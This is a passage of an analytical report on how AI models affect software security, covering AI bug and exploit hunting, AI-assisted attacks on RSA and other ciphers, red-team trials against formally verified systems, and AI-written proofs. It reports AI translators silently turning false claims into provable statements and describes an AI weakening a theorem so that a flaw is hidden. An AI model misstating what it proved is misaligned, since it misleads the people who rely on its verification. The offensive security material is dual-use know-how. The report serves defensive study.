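The gap between the two columns may favor defenders, because a program's developers usually know its rules better than outsiders do. Writing the rules down gives an AI reviewer the help that raised its score from 11 to 20, and is a first step toward a specification. If the project is open source, attackers can read the same rules, so the developer needs to search first. The advantage is also shrinking as models get better at inferring rules. In blind code review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of 21 bugs,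 Opus 4.5 found five, Mythos 5 found 11, and Mythos 5.2 found 15.

Twenty-one bugs from four projects are a small sample, but Anthropic also found previously unknown logic bugs in macOS, the Rust compiler, the security-chip design Caliptra, and the part of Linux that checks small programs before they run inside the kernel. All four are widely used, and other software relies on each of them for its own security.

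Logic bugs are harder to search for without an oracle, but the result can still be easy to check when an attacker wants something concrete, such as money from a smart contract. Anthropic says nearly all the flaws in its smart-contract tests were logic bugs, yet each attack either yields money or doesn't. Mythos Preview exploited every contract in SCONE-Bench. Four Pillars summarizes an earlier experiment on 2,849 live contracts, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each found two unknown flaws, worth $3,694 in simulated takings.

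Defenders can create their own oracles by writing rules as tests. In another Anthropic project, an agent worked out properties that Python libraries should have, such as "sorting a list doesn't change its length," and wrote programs that tested them on many inputs. It found hundreds of possible bugs in popular libraries, and researchers had to review these by hand. Each property is already a small specification, and a prover could try to show that it holds for every input.

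### Exploits in the hands of defenders

Zhuo and colleagues argue that defenders need AI that can attack. They say safeguards on commercial models won't stop attackers for long, because attackers can use models whose weights anyone can download, or train their own. They also stress that attackers can profit even when most attempts fail. An attacker who spent $168 on each of 100 networks and got into only one would have spent $16,800, and that one break-in could still be worth more. They therefore propose building strong offensive agents, keeping them inside audited cyber ranges, and using what these agents discover to train others that can only defend.

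An exploit helps defenders by proving that a reported flaw is real, so maintainers don't waste time on false alarms. It also helps them decide what to fix first. For example, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks reported to Anthropic's program that Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, and those attacks showed which minor flaws mattered. After a fix, defenders can run the exploit again to see whether it still works.

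That last test is weaker than it seems, because a patch that blocks only the reported input, such as 252 in the message program, would pass it. An AI that attacks the patched version might find other inputs that still trigger the bug.

Zhuo and colleagues argue that limits on access fail because closed models can leak or others can reproduce them. This argument also weakens their proposal to confine offensive agents to audited ranges, because such an agent could also leak and would be more dangerous than an ordinary model. The proposal makes sense mainly if attackers would soon have similar agents anyway and defenders use the time before then to remove the flaws those agents would find.

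So far, defenders have had trouble turning findings into fixes. The Decoder reported that Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview and found 23,019 issues, 6,202 of which the model rated high or critical. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives later figures of 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects, with 629 (about 12 percent) confirmed as patched. The true share may be higher, since maintainers may have fixed some flaws without confirming it, but an attacker with the same list would still have had thousands of unpatched flaws to choose from.

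People are still part of the bottleneck. In Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), early users said they needed skilled staff to direct the models and check the results. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Anthropic reported that outside experts agreed with the model's severity ratings for 89 percent of 198 reviewed findings, but did not report how often the model's unfiltered output was wrong. Even if every report came with a working exploit, people would still have to write, test and install the fixes.

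### Targets chosen because they have a flaw

Most of these experiments start from software that has a flaw, which makes their success rates hard to apply to verified software. The chance that an attack on one possible flaw succeeds is

P(the flaw exists) × P(the attacker finds it) × P(the attacker can exploit it).

Every task in ExploitGym and ExploitBench comes with a real flaw and a description of it. This sets the first two factors, the chance that a flaw exists and the chance that the attacker finds it, to 1, so the benchmarks measure only the third, the chance that the attacker can exploit it. An AI that finds a quarter of the flaws that exist and can exploit 40 percent of those it finds would succeed with 10 percent of all flaws. A proof reduces the first factor to zero for the flaws it covers, as long as the trusted base is sound, and an attacker can't make up for that by getting better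 at finding or exploiting flaws. Scores on these benchmarks can't show how many of a real system's flaws a proof would cover.

Zero Energy came closer to a fair test because its designers tried to leave no way in. But it ran ordinary Windows systems, so the result doesn't show how well a network of verified components would have resisted attack.

Like the experiments with AI provers, these trials didn't compare attacks on verified and unverified versions of the same system. In such a comparison, the models would need to break the unverified version. Otherwise, failing to break the verified one might only mean that they were too weak to break either.

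## Offensive uses of proofs, solvers and optimization

Attackers already benefit from checkable outputs, such as working exploits. Formal methods, meaning proofs and the tools that search for them, can also help attackers. In 2018, a group of processor researchers turned a verification technique into a way of generating attacks.

### Attacks that a solver finds

Modern processors save time by running some instructions before confirming that they should run. The processor later discards any results it shouldn't have produced, but the discarded work leaves traces in the cache, a small, fast memory. Another program can detect these traces by timing its own reads. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks, which became public in January 2018, used these traces to steal secrets.

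Caroline Trippel, Daniel Lustig and Margaret Martonosi built CheckMate, which finds attacks of this kind automatically. They also describe the method in *MeltdownPrime and SpectrePrime* (2018). It grew out of tools for checking that a processor reads and writes memory in a permitted order. Those tools take a formal description of the processor and draw a graph of the events in a proposed run, with an arrow from each event to any event that must come later. If the arrows form a loop, some event would have to happen before itself, so the run is impossible. Someone verifying the processor wants to find a loop in every run that gives a forbidden result.

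To find attacks, the researchers instead described a pattern of events that would leak a secret. A *solver*, a program that searches for a combination meeting a list of conditions, then looked for a short program that could produce the pattern without a loop. It found versions of Spectre and Meltdown and a new variant of each. The researchers ran the new Spectre variant on an Intel processor, where it worked about as reliably as the original. They expected existing software fixes to stop both variants but warned that hardware fixes would need to account for them.

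The solver shows only that an attack works in the model of the processor, so someone still has to try it on a real chip. Manufacturers should gain most from this technique, since they have the full design and can search it before they make the chip. Any attack they miss stays useful to attackers for a long time, because the hardware is hard to change once a chip is on sale.

Later tools need less human input and less inside knowledge. CheckMate's users had to write the leak patterns by hand, whereas *SemPat* (2024) describes a tool that generates patterns from a general rule, such as "secrets must not affect anything an observer can measure." Defenders can scan their programs for those patterns. *Automated Template-free Synthesis of Instruction-Centric Leakage Contracts for Black-Box CPUs* (2026) presents a tool that, without access to a processor's internal design, describes what its instructions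 leak. Programmers could use this description to avoid leaky instructions, but attackers could also use it to decide where to look. The tool also reduces the advantage that the manufacturer has from knowing the design.

### Broken keys and forged signatures

Cryptography gives attackers some of the best certificates. In RSA, an old and widely used system, the owner of a key picks two secret prime numbers *p* and *q*, then publishes their product *N* and another number *e*. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) explains that anyone who can factor *N* can work out the private key *d*, a number chosen so that *e* × *d* leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). For a toy key with *N* = 55 and *e* = 3, the factors are 5 and 11, so (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) is 40, and *d* can be 27 because 3 × 27 = 81, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 40.

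Real keys usually have an *N* of at least 2,048 bits, or about 617 digits. Finding the factors of *N* is extremely hard, but one multiplication confirms them. An attacker can check a forged signature just as easily by running the defender's own signature-checking software, which is public.

AI has made it easier to attack smaller RSA keys. In September 2026, Stephen Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics chips (GPUs). He factored an 896-bit challenge number in ten days, using about 30 GPU-years of computing (Eisele, 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*). The same month, researchers forged signatures for a 1,024-bit key without factoring it (TechSpot, *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key*).

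*Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) reports that two Google DeepMind agents then repeated the forgery in under four days. They cut the required computing from 1,380 core-years (one processor core running for 1,380 years) to 391, mainly by optimizing the code. Factoring the key directly would have taken at least 500,000 core-years. The attack also needs about four billion responses from the device that holds the key. Collecting them at 1,000 a second would take 46 days, so a defender monitoring the device would have a good chance of noticing. Standards no longer allow new signatures with 1,024-bit keys. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that keys of 2,048 bits or more remained secure against the agents' methods.

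Defenders gained more from an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that US standards officials were considering for future use. It had survived two years of expert review before Claude Mythos Preview found a hidden symmetry in its mathematics. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that the model worked largely on its own for about 60 hours. For the smallest test version, the work needed to recover a key fell from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. Anthropic says the model also built a test that ran the attack from start to finish. HAWK's designers confirmed the flaw and withdrew the scheme before anyone depended on it.

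Some attacks are much harder to check. The same model found a way to attack a shortened version of AES, the standard cipher for bulk data, 200 to 800 times faster than before. The attack would still take far too long to run, so people had to check the reasoning behind it. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026), researchers spent weeks validating the model's findings.

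In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. They had told the US government and would not publish their methods. US agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*), but the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to new encryption. *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an Axios report that the Trump administration asked the labs to pause this research. Officials feared, among other things, that China might steal it.

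Machine-checkable outputs favor attackers in codebreaking, though they usually favor defenders. An attacker can have a short, conclusive certificate, such as a pair of factors, but a defender has no comparable certificate of security because nobody has proved that factoring is hard. People trust a cipher because many attempts to break it have failed, and a better AI can quickly overturn that evidence. The proof about Signal's code also rests on assumptions supported only by this kind of evidence.

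Defenders can prove conditional results, for example that breaking a system is at least as hard as solving some well-studied problem. They can also replace a weak system. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to *post-quantum* cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers, by the first half of 2027. Both companies say the weaknesses they found don't affect the US post-quantum standards. But replacement takes years for many organizations, and it can't protect messages that an attacker has already copied.

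Several of the new standards rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. In November, Anthropic shared an AI-found quantum algorithm for attacking some lattice problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a review by a group of cryptographers, found that the algorithm would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break the smallest versions of the two standards it examined. Other results in the same collection as the algorithm strengthened the theoretical case for a different family of lattice systems. The group recommends continuing the move to the new standards, using their highest practical security levels, and developing alternatives based on different mathematics.

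### What the Exponential Time Hypothesis result changes

In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture about how hard some computational problems are, with a proof that Lean checked. The refutation doesn't break any cipher in use, though it sounds like bad news for encryption.

The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The solver gets *n* yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions such as "*a* is true, or *b* is false, or *c* is true," and has to decide whether some setting of the variables meets every condition. The hypothesis said that any method needs at least 2 to the power δ*n* steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ above zero. Aaronson (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly

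exp(*n*/√log *n*).

The exponent is *n*/√log *n*. The factor 1/√log *n* keeps shrinking as *n* grows, so no fixed δ works, but it shrinks very slowly. With natural logarithms, it is 0.38 for a thousand variables and 0.27 for a million. An older algorithm takes about 1.307ⁿ steps, which is exp(0.268*n*). If the new formula has no hidden constants, the new algorithm is slower than the old one until *n* passes about a million. At that size, either algorithm would take more than 10^100,000 steps.

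Using the algorithm to find a cipher's key could be far slower than brute force. An attacker can write the search for the key that produced a message as a 3-SAT problem. If that takes 10,000 variables for a cipher with a 128-bit key, the running-time formula gives about 2⁴⁷⁵⁰ steps, compared with 2¹²⁸ for trying every key.

Researchers had shown that many problems have no fast algorithm if the hypothesis, or a stronger version of it, is true. Those proofs are still valid, but the refutation shows that their assumption is false, so they no longer give evidence of how hard the problems are. Lance Fortnow discussed the refutation on the blog Computational Complexity (2026). Designers of encryption choose key lengths mainly by how much computation the best known attacks need. RSA never depended on the hypothesis, because researchers have known for decades how to factor numbers in much less than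 exponential time.

The techniques behind the refutation may matter more to security than the theorem does. CIRG mentions that they have already been used for slightly faster attacks on structured lattices. Less than 24 hours after the refutation appeared, *Deterministic Factoring in Time $N^{o(1)}$* (Rousseau, 2026) used them to prove that there is a method for factoring a number *N* that makes no random choices and whose running time grows more slowly than any fixed power of *N*. The previous best bound for such methods was about $N^{1/5}$. The proof is about 35,000 lines of Lean, but a reader needs to check only a 13-line statement.

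This theorem doesn't threaten RSA either. The number field sieve, the standard method for large keys, already does as well in practice. Rousseau's bound contains constants of unknown size, so it gives no running time for a 2,048-bit key. A similar confusion may have led to rumors in November that AI had cracked RSA. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) traces them partly to AI-generated papers from Google, which proved how long the number field sieve takes but did not make it faster.

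### Proofs that an attack will work

An attacker who can run an attack has little reason to prove anything about it. A proof becomes useful when the attack would take too many resources to try or needs a machine that doesn't exist yet.

*Lean-QuantumAlg* (2026) contains proofs of this kind for attacks by quantum computers. One theorem covers a program that receives only a 2,048-bit RSA number and returns one of its factors with a probability of at least 99 percent, provided the number's prime factors meet a technical condition. A similar theorem covers P-256, an elliptic curve widely used as an alternative to RSA for encryption and signatures. Lean checks each program's probability of success and the limits on the time, memory and operations it needs.

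These theorems have the same logical form as a defender's claim, since by the RSA theorem an attack works on every key of the stated kind. Testing can't establish that, so here the attacker needs a proof too.

For now, defenders probably gain more from it. According to Bischoff's *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*, quantum computers had reached just under 100 *logical qubits*, or error-corrected units of quantum information, by July 2026. That is far too few for either attack. The theorems help defenders judge how soon they have to replace their encryption, though a government deciding whether to pay for a large quantum computer could use the same figures. The proofs hold only for a mathematical model of a quantum computer, so whoever builds the machine has to make it behave like the model.

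### Proving that one has an exploit without showing it

Someone who discovers a serious flaw may want to convince others that it exists without revealing how to exploit it. They can do this with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.

For example, suppose Alice wants to convince Bob, who is color-blind, that two balls have different colors, without telling him which is which. Bob holds the balls behind his back, secretly chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. Alice then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 40 times in a row would be about one in a trillion. So 40 correct answers in a row would convince Bob that the colors differ, but he still wouldn't know which ball is which color.

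For software, the statement is "I know an input that makes this program misbehave." In the message program from earlier, a researcher could prove that some value of `len` overflows the slot without revealing that 252 does. Cheesecloth, a tool presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2023, produces such proofs for real programs. It turns a run of the program into a list of mathematical conditions, and the researcher proves that a secret input meets them all. Its developers demonstrated it on old flaws, including Heartbleed, a famous leak in the OpenSSL encryption library.

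Zero-knowledge proofs could help researchers disclose security flaws. Publishing an exploit endangers users, but a vendor may ignore a private report. With a proof, the researcher can show the public that the flaw is real and put pressure on the vendor without giving attackers the exploit. Anthropic and OpenAI could in principle use the same method to let outsiders check their claims about weaknesses in encryption.

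Zero-knowledge proofs could also help people sell exploits. A buyer doesn't want to pay for something that may not work, and a seller who demonstrates it in full may have given it away. A zero-knowledge proof removes much of this problem by showing that the exploit works without revealing it, whether the buyer is the vendor, a spy agency or a criminal. The proof is therefore worth money to attackers who need to persuade a buyer. It doesn't ensure that the seller will hand over the exploit after payment or hasn't also sold it to someone else.

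In March 2026, Google claimed to have a quantum algorithm that could break a form of elliptic-curve cryptography with 1,175 logical qubits. Experts had thought it would take at least 20 times as many. Google published a zero-knowledge proof of the claim and kept the algorithm secret. But a team led by the computer scientist Keegan Ryan found a flaw that let them "prove" false claims too, including that the attack needed none of the logical operations it depends on. Google corrected the flaw in April. According to Bischoff, the algorithm stayed secret for only a few days.

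An offensive certificate also has a trusted base, and a flaw in it could lead a buyer to pay for an exploit that doesn't exist. Even a sound proof reveals that there is something to find, which makes people search harder.

### Designs that score well in a model

Attackers can also have an AI improve a design until it scores highly in a simulator or a detector classifies it as harmless. A computer can check either result, but the result shows only how the design performs in that simulator or against that detector.

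Optimization widens the gap between simulated and real performance, because it favors designs that the simulator overrates. Suppose an attacker tries 1,000 equally useless designs, and the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points. The top-scoring design will score about 32 points above its true value. Trying more of these designs will raise the top score without producing one that works.

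Attackers can often test directly on the software they are targeting. Someone who buys an antivirus program can change a malicious file until that program accepts it, and the result holds until the vendor updates the program. A detector that runs only on the vendor's servers is harder to practice against because the vendor can limit and record the attempts. The Google DeepMind agents that forged an RSA signature worked against a software imitation of a signing device. A real device might answer more slowly or raise an alarm, although the earlier experiment had used real hardware.

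For physical devices and biological agents, a good score is much further from a working result. Someone has to make the thing and test it, which takes materials, skill and time and may attract attention. Defenders who design medicines, sensors or protective equipment face the same gap, and usually have to meet a higher standard of reliability and safety. But they can test openly, share their results and use the measurements to correct their models.

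## Trials and bug hunts against verified software

Nearly all the attack experiments so far used ordinary software. In a smaller group of studies, skilled people or automatic tools attacked software that carries proofs. The best known is High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a DARPA program that hired professional attackers to break into vehicles before and after researchers rebuilt the vehicles' software.

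### A quadcopter and a helicopter

*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the work on a commercially available quadcopter with open-source software and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough to carry two pilots. Researchers developed their methods on the quadcopter, and people with access to the helicopter then applied them to it.

The attackers, known as the red team, had the source code and all the documentation, and spent six weeks on the first assessment. They found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. They could connect to the quadcopter in flight, tell it to ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and fly the aircraft themselves.

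The builders delivered a new quadcopter after 16 months. They had replaced its processor, added an operating system, and rewritten much of its software, including flight control and communications, in Ivory, a language designed to prevent memory errors. They proved that the new system never misuses memory, drops any message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials, and eventually acts on every valid message that reaches it. The red team spent another six weeks trying to disrupt the aircraft by wireless attack and failed.

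For the next, harder round, the builders gave the quadcopter a second computer for communications and flight plans. They used the seL4 kernel to divide it into two partitions that could not interfere with each other. One held the verified code, including all the code that communicated with the ground station. The other held ordinary Linux and a camera application, because real aircraft nearly always contain some unverified software. Boeing set up the helicopter similarly.

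This time the red team also received administrator access to the Linux partition, so they could run any code there. After six weeks they had not broken in from outside, escaped from the partition or disrupted the flight of either aircraft. In one test they attacked from inside the quadcopter during flight and destroyed the camera application, but the aircraft kept flying.

The second round is better evidence for the proofs than the first because the attackers already controlled Linux. They didn't need to get past a password or find a bug in the radio code, so the main remaining obstacles were seL4 and the way the builders had configured it.

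### What the red team still found

Draper Laboratory led the red team, which included commercial penetration testers and researchers from Oxford University. Its final report, *The Fracture Project* (2017), states that the team found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or isolation failures in the verified components it assessed in the last phase, but that the finished vehicles still had vulnerabilities.

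Some problems came from specifications that didn't match what the builders wanted. The team got an aircraft to violate its geofence, the boundary it was supposed to stay inside, and found a way to make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because the model of its braking was poor. Others arose when non-experts used the verification tools and assumed guarantees the tools didn't provide.

Communications were the weakest area. For nearly every critical communications flaw in the original vehicles, the team found a corresponding one in the final vehicles. The program had put many aspects of communications security out of scope early on, and none of the tools' developers had claimed to prove the cryptography secure. The team found that an early version of the quadcopter's new communications code allowed a *replay attack*, in which an attacker records a genuine message and resends it. A proof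 that the aircraft drops messages without valid credentials doesn't rule out this attack, because the recorded message has valid credentials.

HACMS also can't show how much of the improvement came from the proofs, because the builders changed so much else. The original quadcopter had no security at all, so requiring credentials alone would have blocked the simplest attacks. A memory-safe language removes many flaws even without further proofs about the program. The first rebuilt quadcopter also had slightly fewer features than the original. The builders received the red team's findings after each round, so the later vehicles had fixes for the weaknesses that team was good at finding.

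Even the isolation came partly from the design, since a small kernel that keeps programs apart limits the damage from a break-in whether or not anyone has verified it. Heiser (2026) makes this point in *seL4*, but adds that QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, commercial operating systems built on small kernels, have had critical vulnerabilities. A good design alone therefore doesn't guarantee what the seL4 team proved, though the HACMS results don't show how an unverified small kernel would have done against the same attackers.

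The attackers' goals were limited too. Physical attacks were out of scope, and the program assumed that the hardware was correct. Six weeks is also short compared with a helicopter's service life. A team with a 30 percent chance of breaking in during any six-week period would fail twice in a row about half the time.

### Random programs against compilers

Compilers allow a cleaner comparison, because a verified compiler and an ordinary one do the same job. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the instructions it produces behave as the source program specifies. Its developers report that in March 2026 it qualified for use with a computer on the ATR 42 and 72 airliners.

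*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random valid C programs. The group used it for differential fuzzing, comparing the results from several compilers. Over three years, they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

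CompCert also had bugs, but they were in its model of the hardware and in its front end, which reads the source code and which nobody had verified at the time. Csmith found bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler it tested, where most optimization happens, but found none in CompCert's verified middle stages after about six years of processor time. CompCert's developers have since fixed and verified the front end, according to Fisher and colleagues.

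CompCert optimizes less than its main rivals, and a simpler compiler has fewer places for bugs. GCC and Clang can also compile a million random programs with at most one visible error when their optimizations are turned off. But CompCert's code runs about twice as fast as GCC's unoptimized code and only 12 percent slower than GCC's code at one of its higher optimization settings. So CompCert optimizes a good deal without the errors that Csmith found elsewhere. This is some of the best evidence that a proof removes bugs that ordinary development leaves in.

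AI has since made it much faster to find compiler bugs. In SemiAnalysis' *finding miscompiles for fun not profit*, a compiler engineer describes spending more than $10,000 in one afternoon in 2026 on AI agents that searched for bugs in LLVM, the unverified software behind Clang and the Rust compiler. The agents found hundreds of plausible bugs, including many that make LLVM generate wrong code. Nobody appears to have published a similar hunt against CompCert, or an attack on seL4 by current AI models. Both would be valuable because AI agents can read the code and choose where to look, while Csmith only generates random programs.

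### An AI agent attacks a verified library

One AI bug hunt did target a verified program. Ten AI agents had built lean-zip, a new version of the zlib compression library, and proved in Lean that compressing and then decompressing any data under 1 GB returns the original data. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how its author had Claude attack lean-zip in April 2026. The author first removed the proofs and documentation so that Claude wouldn't give up early on learning that the code was verified.

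Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and wrote 48 malicious files modeled on old zlib flaws. In more than 105 million runs, it found no memory errors in the verified code but found two flaws elsewhere.

The first was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive headers, and the agents had proved nothing about that part. It accepted the size listed in a file's header without checking it, so a 156-byte file with a listed size of exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

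The second bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs rely on. When a program requests memory for an array, the runtime adds 24 bytes for a header. If the requested size is enormous, the sum wraps around to a small number, as in the faulty check `len + 4 <= 16`. The program then gets a tiny block of memory and can write far past its end. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

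The clean result for the verified code is less impressive than it looks, because the experiment tested Lean and its runtime more than the proof. Claude's tools were mainly for finding memory errors and crashes, and Lean prevents most memory errors in any program, with or without a proof, as Ivory did on the quadcopter. The theorem is about getting the right data back.

### Two versions of one proof checker

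A study of a proof checker inside Linux comes closer to comparing verified and unverified versions of the same program. Linux lets people load small programs into its kernel after checking that they are safe. The built-in check is crude and rejects many safe programs, so a research project called BCF lets people supply a proof of safety when that check fails. The proof is tested by a checker in the kernel, which is about 5,000 lines of C. A bug in this checker could let an attacker run unsafe code with full control of the machine.

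In *Keel*, Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026) found 13 bugs in BCF's checker while working out a formal description of it. In some cases the checker accepted a proof step without checking it. Another bug was in a rule that holds for ordinary integers but fails for fixed-size numbers, where 64 × 2 can wrap around to −128. This bug was enough for the researchers to forge a 13-step proof that the checker accepted for any claim.

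They then wrote a replacement, Keel, with help from Claude and Gemini. They proved in Lean that Keel accepts a proof only if the claim is true, never misuses memory, and finishes within time proportional to the size of its input. Keel rejected the forged proofs. The researchers also generated 64 million test proofs by altering real ones, and none made Keel crash, hang or leak memory.

Security didn't reduce usefulness here. The two checkers gave the same verdict on all 1,588 program files in the test set, and Keel was 1.3 times as fast. The comparison also avoids much of the trouble with HACMS, because both checkers read the same format and do the same job in the same place.

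The people who built Keel also ran the tests, and they knew about the 13 bugs in the older checker. They did not have independent attackers spend the same effort on both versions. Keel's guarantee depends on the tool that prints its C code, the C compiler, and the part of Linux that determines which claim needs proof.

Lean has far more users than either checker, and it has also had bugs other than the one its developers fixed in July 2026. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrates a bug that made Lean display a bogus proof of the theorem as checked. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1.

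### The trial that is still missing

No published trial appears to have had independent attackers spend equal effort on verified and unverified versions of the same program. *Do Unit Proofs Work?* (2025) offers a partial substitute. It describes an experiment in which researchers put known memory-safety vulnerabilities back into software and tested whether attempts at *unit proofs* would expose them. In a unit proof, a tool checks one function on every input up to a size limit.

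Unit proofs written by a standard procedure exposed 66 of 89 vulnerabilities, or 74 percent. They exposed another 8 after the researchers made changes such as raising a limit or including more of the surrounding code. The proofs missed the remaining 15, 10 of them because the tool ran out of memory. The researchers also found 19 new defects. Defenders who had written such proofs before release could have caught about three quarters of the 89 vulnerabilities. But the experiment covered only selected functions, and nobody tried to attack what was left.

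A direct trial could use open-source libraries like the 123 that Anthropic and Theorem worked on. Researchers would prepare four versions of each library, all with the same features:

- the current release
- the release after an AI bug search that costs as much as a proof
- a version with any design changes that the proof requires, but without the proof or the fixes that came from it
- the proved version

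Comparing the last two would separate the effect of the proof from the effect of the design, which HACMS couldn't do. Comparing the second and fourth would show whether a defender gets more from a proof or from spending the same money on searching for bugs.

Several AI models and human teams would then attack every version, without knowing which was which. They would try to do something a real attacker wants, such as read a secret or run their own code, and they could use any flaw in the running program, including its compiler and runtime. Judges would record whether each successful attack broke the proved property or bypassed it. Raising the attackers' budgets in steps from $100 to $10,000 would measure the attacker's investment *A* for each version, and the cost of preparing the versions would give the defender's investment *D*.

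Such a trial would be affordable. If attackers could break 60 percent of the unproved versions and 30 percent of the proved ones, a trial of about 40 libraries would have a good chance of detecting the difference. Spending $10,000 on attacking each of the 160 versions would cost $1.6 million, plus the cost of preparing them. ARIA could run a small trial during its program's attack weeks by also giving its attackers unproved counterparts of the software.

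### Flaws at the edges of proofs

In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues studied three verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate to provide one service, and found 16 bugs. Most were in the interface code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the rest of the machine. The others were in the specifications and the verification tools. They found none in the protocols the developers had proved correct, although protocols are the hardest part of such a system to get right.

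HACL*, a verified cryptography library used in Firefox and Linux, has a similar record. It has 135,000 lines of C and assembly generated from verified source code, plus 1,800 lines of unverified interface code, about 1.3 percent of the total. Bhargavan (2026), who helped develop the library, reports in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that over nine years the developers twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the interface code. The proofs may not explain all of this difference, because the interface code has to handle variations between machines, and the developers could not test it on every machine.

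Bhargavan also wrote in February 2026 that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code of libcrux, a newer library. Symbolic Software (2026), a company that reviews cryptography, responded by reporting two errors in a libcrux specification and one in a correctness proof. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) later counted 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. The disagreement is partly about whether a specification counts as verified code, but that question matters little to users, who can't rely on a proof if its specification is wrong. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptography, but also found that the two projects differed greatly in how clearly they told users what they had proved.

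Software written by AI also has flaws at these edges. *The Prover Is the Judge* describes a project in which AI agents wrote most of about 78,000 lines of security software. The prover accepted all 49,280 statements it had to check, but standard test data and trial connections to other programs still exposed defects, such as a key derivation with two fields in the wrong order. The agents had proved only that this code would run without errors, and nobody had specified the order.

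Bhargavan sees this pattern as a benefit because reviewers can concentrate on the small part of the code that has no proof. Attackers can do the same, and someone looking for a flaw in HACL* would do well to start with the 1,800 lines of interface code rather than the 135,000 generated lines. Defenders can search those 1,800 lines more thoroughly than they could search the whole library, or extend the proof to cover them, as CompCert's developers did with their front end. They can't extend the proof to cover the specification, which people still have to compare with what they want.

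## Whether AI-written proofs state the right thing

An AI that can write a proof can also write the statement it proves. This is convenient because most people describe what they want from software in ordinary language and can't write a formal specification. But if the statement is wrong, a valid proof protects nobody, and it can do harm if people stop testing the software because someone called it verified. In 2026, several research groups measured how often AI gets the statement wrong.

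### How an impossible premise makes anything provable

If 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, changed the 45 to 51, which makes the claim false. They then gave it to Kimina, an AI model that translates mathematics into Lean. Kimina's translation was true, because it had silently made *x* a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) instead of a real number:

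for every natural number *x*, if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51.

If *x* is a natural number, 3^x can be 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, but never 5. The premise that 3^x = 5 is therefore impossible, and a statement with an impossible premise is true whatever its conclusion, because no number can satisfy the premise and violate the conclusion. Lean would accept a proof from this premise that 3^(x+2) is 51, or 52, or any other number. When Kimina translated the original claim, in which 3^(x+2) is 45, it correctly made *x* a real number.

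Cornish and colleagues use the term *silent correction* for cases where an AI translates a false claim into a provable statement. To measure how often this happens, they took 12,784 steps from solutions to mathematics problems that experts had marked as free of errors. An AI altered each step to make it false, and eight AI systems translated both versions into Lean. Another AI then searched for a proof of each translation or of its negation. If it proved the translation of an altered step, the translation had removed the error.

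All four models trained for this kind of translation often corrected errors silently. Goedel handled correct steps best but was also the most likely to hide errors in this way. Cornish and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of training models to produce statements that can be proved. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, silently corrected errors much less often. The method gives only a lower bound on mistakes, because it misses any mistranslation that leaves true claims true and false claims false.

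A premise that can be met can still hide a security flaw if it excludes the inputs that trigger the flaw. Suppose someone asks an AI to prove that the message program with the faulty check never writes outside its 16-byte slot. The AI might state the theorem as "for every `len` up to 12, the message fits in the slot." The checker would accept a proof of this theorem, because the faulty program goes wrong only for values from 252 to 255. An attacker could still send 252 and make the program write outside the slot.

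Rules about who may use a system can also have no effect. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) examined 113 formal clauses meant to restrict access and found that 12 applied to no request. One restricted "Registered Private Receivers," but all 16 private receivers in the system's data were unregistered. Because the clause never blocked anything, it passed an automatic check that it never blocked a legitimate request.

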